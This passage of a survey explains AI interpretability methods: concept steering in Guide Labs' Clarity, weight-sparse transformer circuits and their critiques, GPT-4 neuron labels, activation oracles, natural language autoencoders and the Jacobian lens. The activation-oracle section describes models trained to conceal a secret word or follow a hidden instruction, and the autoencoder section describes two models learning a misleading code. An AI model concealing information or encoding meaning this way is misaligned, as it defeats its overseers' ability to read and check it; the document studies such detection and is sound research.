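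In June 2026, Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot based on Steerling-8B, as an invitation-only research preview. Users can click on a piece of its answer to see the concepts behind it and the most similar pieces of training text. Similarity alone doesn't show that the model learned the answer from that text. The launch announcement lists tracing an answer to the relevant parts of the user's input as a coming feature, so users couldn't yet check that part of the company's claim.

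Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept, much as the birdwatcher corrected the gull's legs. In one of the company's demonstrations, the model answered a question about African animals by describing fish after someone strengthened "Marine Sea Life". The demonstration is better evidence than a list of concepts because it shows that changing the concept changes the text. It doesn't rule out leakage, because the score for "yellow legs" can change a model's answer and still carry other information about the bird.

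Guide Labs' other demonstration started with a description of a computer scientist as a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and the company concluded that people could be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. The demonstration doesn't support that conclusion, because removing words such as "man" from the output doesn't show that the model would rate men and women equally. To find out, someone would have to give it identical applications under male and female names, with and without the concept suppressed.

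## Language models trained with few connections

Steerling-8B's concepts have names because its developers built them in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited how many connections a language model could have instead of supplying concepts. A neuron in an ordinary model may connect to thousands of others, so tracing its output soon leads to almost every part of the model. If a neuron has only a few connections, a person might be able to follow them all.

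### How attention compares positions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each number is a channel. Every layer reads from some of these channels and adds its results to others.

These models have two kinds of layer. An MLP layer uses ordinary neurons to process each token separately. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several units called heads. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The keys help determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values contain that information.

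For example, suppose a line of Python code begins `print("hello`, which the model receives as the three tokens `print`, `("` and `hello`. At `hello`, a head has a query of 1, and the tokens' keys are 0, 5 and 0. Softmax gives the middle token a weight of 0.987 and the others less than 0.01 each. If the value is 1 for `("` and 0 for the other two, the head outputs 0.987. If the string had begun with `('` instead, and that token had the same key but a value of −1, the head would output −0.987. Checking whether the output is above zero would then distinguish double quotation marks from single ones.

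### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at each point in the network.

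The one exception to sparsity is a full table of scores for which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit's nodes can be neurons, channels inside an attention head, or places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

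The program learns an on/off switch for every node, and its training penalises both mistakes on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, rather than at zero, so it no longer varies with the text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

### Closing a string

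In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. One of the 20 tasks is to choose between `")` and `')`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for it with 12 nodes and 9 edges. These are its main parts:

| Part | Activation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote detector" neuron, first MLP layer | Positive for both `("` and `('` | Supplies the key |
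| "Quote type classifier" neuron, first MLP layer | Positive for `("`, negative for `('` | Supplies the value |
| Query of one attention head, layer 10 | Positive and constant | Gives tokens with a high key a high score |
| Output of the same head | Positive after `("`, negative after `('` | Favours `")` or `')` |

The first neuron tests whether a token is an opening quotation mark, and the second tests which type it is. The head compares the keys at different positions, takes nearly all its information from the quotation mark, and copies the type to the end of the text. In English, the rule is "find the opening quotation mark and close the string with the same type".

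The query doesn't appear to depend on the text. To check this, the researchers replaced it with a constant across all the training data. The model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from zeroing this part of the head.

The English rule is slightly broader than the circuit. Suppose the code contains `print("a")` and then `print('b`. If both opening quotation marks have the same key, the head gives them equal weight, and their values cancel out. The published description includes nothing that gives the more recent mark more weight. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who claim to understand the mechanism only on their task's inputs. The full model may use other units for such code. Across all the training text, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The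 researchers say they picked this channel because it is unusually clear.

### Removing the circuit and removing everything else

Pruning shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, because the model still performs well when every other node is fixed at its average. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed its nodes instead and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

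One sparse model predicted code about as well as a dense model, meaning a model without the limit on weights. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at the same level of performance.

In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the nodes outside the quotation-mark circuit still contribute their averages after pruning. The pruning procedure also rescales and shifts the final scores, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. The paper's description of the circuit as still working "if we remove the rest of the model" is therefore a little too strong.

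Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable. If the quote detector outputs 3 for one `("` and 5 for another, swapping the two should make no difference. It also requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on real text, not just its average, without affecting the result. The circuits met the first condition for only some tasks, and early experiments suggested that the second was much harder to satisfy than the test using averages.

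### Brackets and variables

In a second task, the model must close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket detector" over all the text so far. A second head checks whether this average is high enough for two closing brackets.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But if the nested list reaches 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

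Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, and it did make more of these errors on longer lists. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Similarly capable dense models made the long-list error too. The tests on the full model are stronger evidence than the removal tests, because the explanation predicted mistakes on new inputs and could easily have been wrong.

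The researchers call the circuit's averaged signal "list depth", but this label is inaccurate because the signal measures the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets. That proportion correlates with depth only when the lists are of similar length and no stray brackets come before them.

Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit by hand. For example, they removed a later attention layer that seemed only to amplify the signal, and strengthened the signal to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The total for the quotation-mark circuit is 41. They think someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to trace this way.

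A third circuit, only partly understood, tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow it. When the code creates the variable with `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name "current" to the `set()` token. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type from it.

Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen the three tasks because their circuits looked simple. The other 17 tasks have measured circuits but no comparable explanation.

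### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the computation needed for training "a terrible cost" of getting very clean circuits.

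Sparsity also makes models less capable. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Gao and colleagues couldn't sustain both improvements beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and according to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that remains difficult. Gao's team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and looking for patterns that might recur in more capable systems.

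The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each layer. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to indicate a single quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single one. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

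These tests show that the dense model has some representation of quote type that the bridge can alter, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers chose the channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a less drastic method, which takes a model after ordinary training and trains it further to use fewer attention connections. The model predicts text as well as before and uses fewer heads and connections to perform its tasks. Since the study mainly changed attention, most of the model's other weights stay as dense as they were.

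### A pruned circuit can differ from the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found several signs that they didn't describe what the original models were doing.

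One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store," with "she", or with "he" for a male name. Drori changed the correct answers to nonsense, "when" for a woman and "is" for a man. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 per cent of these answers right. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to produce. But pruning may partly create the circuits it finds, since it can extract one for a task the model never learned.

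Some nodes also changed their meaning. One responded positively to male names in the original model, but negatively to female names in the pruned one. An explanation based on the pruned model would therefore be wrong about what this node does in the original.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match Leo. The pruning examples always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. With two names of the same gender, only the first rule works. The largest original model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points. Of the 77 runs that reached the target, many produced a circuit that was almost always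 wrong when the names had the same gender.

This is the garage-door problem again, because such a circuit matches the model only on sentences like those used to find it.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to all of Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also tested their bracket explanation on the unpruned model, a kind of test that Drori's circuits failed. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A commenter on Drori's post suggested deleting random or deliberately difficult combinations of nodes, so that a circuit can't succeed just because the errors from its missing parts cancel out.

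In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) show that the choice of method also affects whether two models seem to share a circuit. They trained models with about 416 million weights, including zeros, to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared a dense model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

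Their circuits still contained useful information. In the sparse model, some components belonged to the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components made the model worse at the combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on the simple ones.

### What sparse training builds in

A sparse model's design guarantees that each unit has few connections, and anyone with the weights can list them. Unlike the training of an essence neural network, this design doesn't give any unit a purpose. Researchers named the "quote detector" after choosing a task about quotation marks, using pruning to find the relevant nodes, and looking at what made them active.

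Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many individual weights they could interpret without first choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules passed this test for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model. In two models that shared a design and training text, the figure was 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one.

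The second comparison is fairer, and it supports the claim that sparsity makes individual weights easier to understand. But most nonzero weights still had no reliable short rule for when they matter. The study covered only MLP layers, and such a rule doesn't explain what a weight contributes.

Limiting the number of active neurons is another way to get short traces. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95 per cent of that probability, and without them only 20 per cent remains. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, although one prompt needed more than 50 to keep 95 per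 cent. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for a whole task. The circuits in *Sparse Transformer* also contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out how attention selected which earlier words to use.

Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts in image classifiers. If so, researchers could trace some circuits through the neurons of existing models, without training a sparse model. They would still have to work out what each neuron responds to and check that the model uses the circuit they traced.

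## Descriptions of neurons and activations written by language models

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to inspect one at a time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a newer model, GPT-4, to write a label for each one.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

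*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the method, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 receives only the label and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Researchers call this simulation.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

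If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated activation, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a successful example, a neuron in GPT-2's fifth layer that GPT-4 labelled as responding to citations. The neuron's real activations on a passage citing "Testament of Moses 1:16–17" matched the label.

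According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI describes most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". People wrote better labels than GPT-4, and the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neurons responded to them.

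A wrong label can still get a high score. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, and GPT-4 labels it "the word 'stop'". If "stop" appears five times in a 100-token text, four of them after "don't" or "won't", the simulation predicts 1 for all five and the label scores 0.89. If only one of the five follows "don't" or "won't", the label scores 0.44.

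### Testing labels as claims

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the label and no other text. Roughly 1,700 labels, the top 0.6 per cent, had scored at least 0.8, and they tested 300 of these.

For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and the language model judged whether these passages fit the label. The researchers then checked the test sentences by hand.

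On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the examples that fit their labels. Only 50 per cent of the examples that activated them fit the labels. These three labels each describe part of a neuron's behaviour:

| Label | Text where the label was right | Matching text that didn't activate the neuron | Other text that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | A music class every Wednesday | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
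| Four-digit years | Castro taking power in 1959 | "2003" | A sentence about revamping a website |
| Colour-related words | A violet and pink sky | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |

The labels were much better than random ones, which had no predictive value in the same test. But a label's original score barely correlated with how well it did (−0.1). All 300 labels had high original scores, so there was little variation to correlate.

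Huang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the texts used to calculate the original score. OpenAI used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001.

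Their test is also stricter than OpenAI's claim. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while OpenAI said only that the best labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A label could be right about the strongest activations and wrong about many weak ones, which would still mislead anyone who took "days of the week" as a complete description of the neuron.

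A second test examined how the neurons affect the model's output. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should affect how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers proposed replacing that activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" and checking whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001. In tests of this kind, they found no evidence of the effects that the neurons' labels implied.

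The neurons could still have an effect even if changing one makes little difference, because a model may spread a concept over many neurons. Combining neurons with similar labels gave only modest support for this idea. A probe trained on 16 of them scored 0.73 on a measure that combines the two percentages above, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on 16 random neurons.

### Different causes of a bad label

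Some neurons have several unrelated roles. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* repeats the original work's example of neurons that respond to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". No short phrase can describe such a neuron, no matter how good the model that writes it is. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to explain such neurons, but it still scores the explanations by correlation.

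In other cases the neuron has one role, but the description is too coarse. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes an image neuron that responds mostly to birds, with different kinds of bird activating it to different degrees. The label "birds" correctly describes when the neuron is active, but doesn't explain why some birds activate it more than others. The paper therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, "3 × gull + 1 × sparrow" would predict a stronger response to gulls than to sparrows. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary words can also be vague. People disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, so a label may itself need an explanation.

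If the model that writes the label is wrong about a concept and the simulator makes the same error, the wrong label will get a high score. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* therefore recommends using one model to write labels and a different one as the simulator.

Finally, a label can describe perfectly when a neuron activates but leave out its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help later layers capitalize the next word or count sentences. The label "full stops" would get the same score in both cases, and researchers could distinguish them only by changing the activation.

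### Newer ways of labelling

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends simulation to images. It labels one neuron "concept related to lamps", and its simulator predicts which patches of a picture will activate that neuron. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) has a language model record whether a concept is best explained by the input text, the predicted next token, or both. This gives a reader some idea of a concept's effect, but a concept doesn't necessarily cause the next token that often accompanies it.

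Concept induction labels neurons with logical descriptions instead of free text. It needs an ontology, which is a formal hierarchy of categories and relations. For example, an ontology might classify ovens and fridges as kitchen appliances, and kitchen appliances as household objects. As in inductive logic programming, a program searches for a description that fits the positive examples, which are the images that activate the neuron, and none of the negative ones.

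Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of ovens, fridges and dishwashers but not to pictures of beds. The label "kitchen appliance" fits all these examples, whereas "household object" would include beds and "oven" would leave out fridges and dishwashers. The label has an exact meaning because the ontology specifies what belongs to the category. But the program can use only categories that somebody has put in the ontology, and several may fit equally well. Like simulation, this method describes when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does.

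In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) choose words first and then look for them in the network. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, explains an image classifier without changing it. For each class, a language model lists 25 visible features, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a piece of text, then scores every feature at every location in the training images.

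These scores form a table $\mathbf{S}$, with a row for each location and a column for each name. The classifier's own activations at the same locations form another table, $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$. The program keeps $\mathbf{S}$ fixed and looks for the table $\mathbf{W}$ that makes this approximation as close as possible:

$$\bar{\mathbf{A}} \approx \mathbf{S}\mathbf{W}^\top$$

Each column of $\mathbf{W}$ is a direction, or pattern of activations, for one name. If a location scores 0.3 for "pointy ears" and 0.1 for "whiskers", the activations there should be roughly 0.3 times the ear pattern plus 0.1 times the whisker pattern. For a new image, the program takes the activations and solves for how much of each pattern is present, without using CLIP.

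Akash and colleagues compared their method with three others that also break activations into patterns but don't name them. They measured how well adding the most important patterns restores the classifier's decision (insertion) and how much removing them damages it (deletion). Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Everyday objects: insertion | Everyday objects: deletion | Scenes: insertion | Scenes: deletion |
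|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The named patterns did best on insertion and second best on deletion. When the program also set the values in $\mathbf{S}$, accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell sharply, so the names seem to help the program find patterns that matter to the classifier.

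These tests check the patterns but don't check whether their names are correct. If CLIP confused whiskers with the mouth around them, the pattern named "whiskers" would respond to mouths. Removing it could still change the decision, and the scores would be the same whether the pattern was named "whiskers" or "mouth".

### Asking one model about another's activations

A neuron's label summarises its behaviour over many texts, while other methods describe a model's activations at one point in one text. The model under study is called the target. The describer, usually a copy of the target, is the model that puts the target's activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a describer that has not been trained for this task and prompts it with a question about the activation. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer such questions.

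Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a wider range of tasks. The question to an oracle might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a placeholder for each of the target's activations. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation from the target to the describer's own:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

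Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the describer's activation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the target's, and the double bars stand for length. If $\mathbf{h}$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $\mathbf{v}$ is (0, 10), the formula adds (0, 5) to $\mathbf{h}$ and gives (3, 9). The result is the same if $\mathbf{v}$ is (0, 1), so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its strength.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

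- questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

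Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can reveal information that isn't in the text, using models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, the target model followed a hidden instruction it had received in code. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent.

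On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, oracles did at least as well as the best of the methods that use only the model's text inputs and outputs, such as getting it to continue "The secret is...". Oracles are also simple to use, since researchers can ask one question instead of tuning a procedure for each task.

However, Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracle to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one. It also gives no trace of how it produced the answer, so someone who wanted to know why the answer was "tree" would have to explain the oracle as well.

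### Where the answers come from

Suppose the target is given the text "United States", and the describer receives the target's activations and a question about the country's currency. The answer "the dollar" is correct, but it might not be evidence that the target encodes this fact. The describer could recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply the currency from its own training.

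Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this in Patchscopes and LIT. Information is privileged, in their sense, if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They began with six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared answers from activations with answers from a model that received only the original text and the question. These are the average accuracies for two target models:

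| What the describer receives | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| One activation, no training (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All activations from a layer, after training (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| The text, with no activations | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Llama answered 82 per cent of the questions about currencies correctly, against 79 per cent for LIT, and 76 per cent of those about athletes' sports, against 84 per cent for LIT. A describer could therefore score well on these questions by reconstructing the text, though this doesn't prove that describers work that way.

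A better test needs facts that the target knows and the describer doesn't. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of biographies of fictional people, and trained only the target on them. In one version, each person's details fit common associations with their name. Another version shuffled the details among people, and a third used made-up names and details. The results for country of origin, with Llama as the target, were:

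| Version | From the text alone | From activations (LIT) |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Details shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% |

The describer did well only when it could guess a country from a name. When the details were shuffled, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

The researchers also reversed the test by training the describer, but not the target, on the made-up people. A faithful description of the target's activations would then score zero, but LIT gave the "correct" answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers, but even those guesses drew on facts that the target had never been trained on.

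Karvonen and colleagues answered this criticism with their own version of the shuffled data. Their oracles were trained only on the original model's activations, so they could not have learned the new facts in training. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training set for three openly available models, and reached 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Some information must therefore have come from the activations.

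But it was a small part of the information stored in the target models. When asked directly, the openly available models correctly answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people. An oracle is therefore a poor substitute for asking a cooperative model, and is most likely to be useful when a model conceals something.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text reconstruction still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and a stronger injected signal. It also reports that oracles with extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A probe may therefore work just as well for a specific yes/no question when labelled examples are available.

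Li and colleagues suggest a further control, which uses questions that the target and the describer answer differently when given the same text. If the describer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it has probably used information from them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a similar check, which keeps the candidate descriptions the same, swaps in the activation from another text, and tests whether the ranking changes.

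### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle's training answers come from people, other models or the surrounding text, because nobody has a correct description of an activation to train on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that doesn't need correct descriptions. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both models receive a reward if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

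Researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and reconstructing every activation as $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ scores 0.

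Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve, and that the company uses the method when it tests new models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that both models first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The descriptions therefore begin as summaries of the input, whether or not the target model represents the text that way.

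A description can also receive a high reward without being true, because it only has to identify the activation. It can do this by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

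A model given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, rebuilt the activation with an FVE of 0.64. The full method reached about 0.8, so most of its success could come from descriptions quoting the text. The paper nevertheless concludes from its other evaluations that this isn't currently a major problem.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests what happens when training deliberately starts with bad guesses, such as the claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as those from a normal start, although 99.3 per cent of the statements in the descriptions were still implausible. The two models had in effect learned a code in which "dogs" could stand for baking.

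With a normal start, the share of plausible statements still fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during training. The researchers don't know whether this would happen in larger models, and plausibility is only a stand-in for truth. But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction isn't enough to validate a description.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives better evidence that the descriptions depend on the activation and not just on the text. It combined activations from three words to represent a fourth. For example, subtracting "Paris" from "France" and adding "Rome" should give something like "Italy". If the method mentioned Italy only after mentioning France or Rome, that would suggest it was free-associating. When the activations came from the words themselves, the target word appeared just as often in descriptions that mentioned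 neither of those two input words. At another position in the prompt, one of the four models did depend partly on the input words.

### What a model can put into words

The methods so far rely on a second model to find the words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for the parts of an activation that make the model itself likely to say a particular word. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a tiny change to an activation in one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand texts:

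$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at token $t'$, the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$, and then by the weights the model normally uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a high score means the activation tends to make the model say that token in general, even if the model won't say it in this text.

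For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If a simplified activation were (5, 1, 7), with the numbers representing "spider", "ant" and everything else, the swap would give (1, 5, 7). The model's answer changed to 6.

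Changing the named concept changed the answer as expected from its name, which is the kind of evidence the neuron labels lacked. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the concept gave the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Most of an activation is not in this form. About 25 of the lens's words are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers also took Sonnet's activations when it was about to talk about a concept and split each one into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped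 the remainder.

Information that a model can't report may still affect its behavior. In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in every case, so someone reading only the lens would have wrongly assumed that the word explained the continuation too.

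Some information enters the expressible part only when a task calls for it. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. The model therefore had the line length in a form it could use to break lines but not to state the length, although a question was enough to bring the number into the expressible part.

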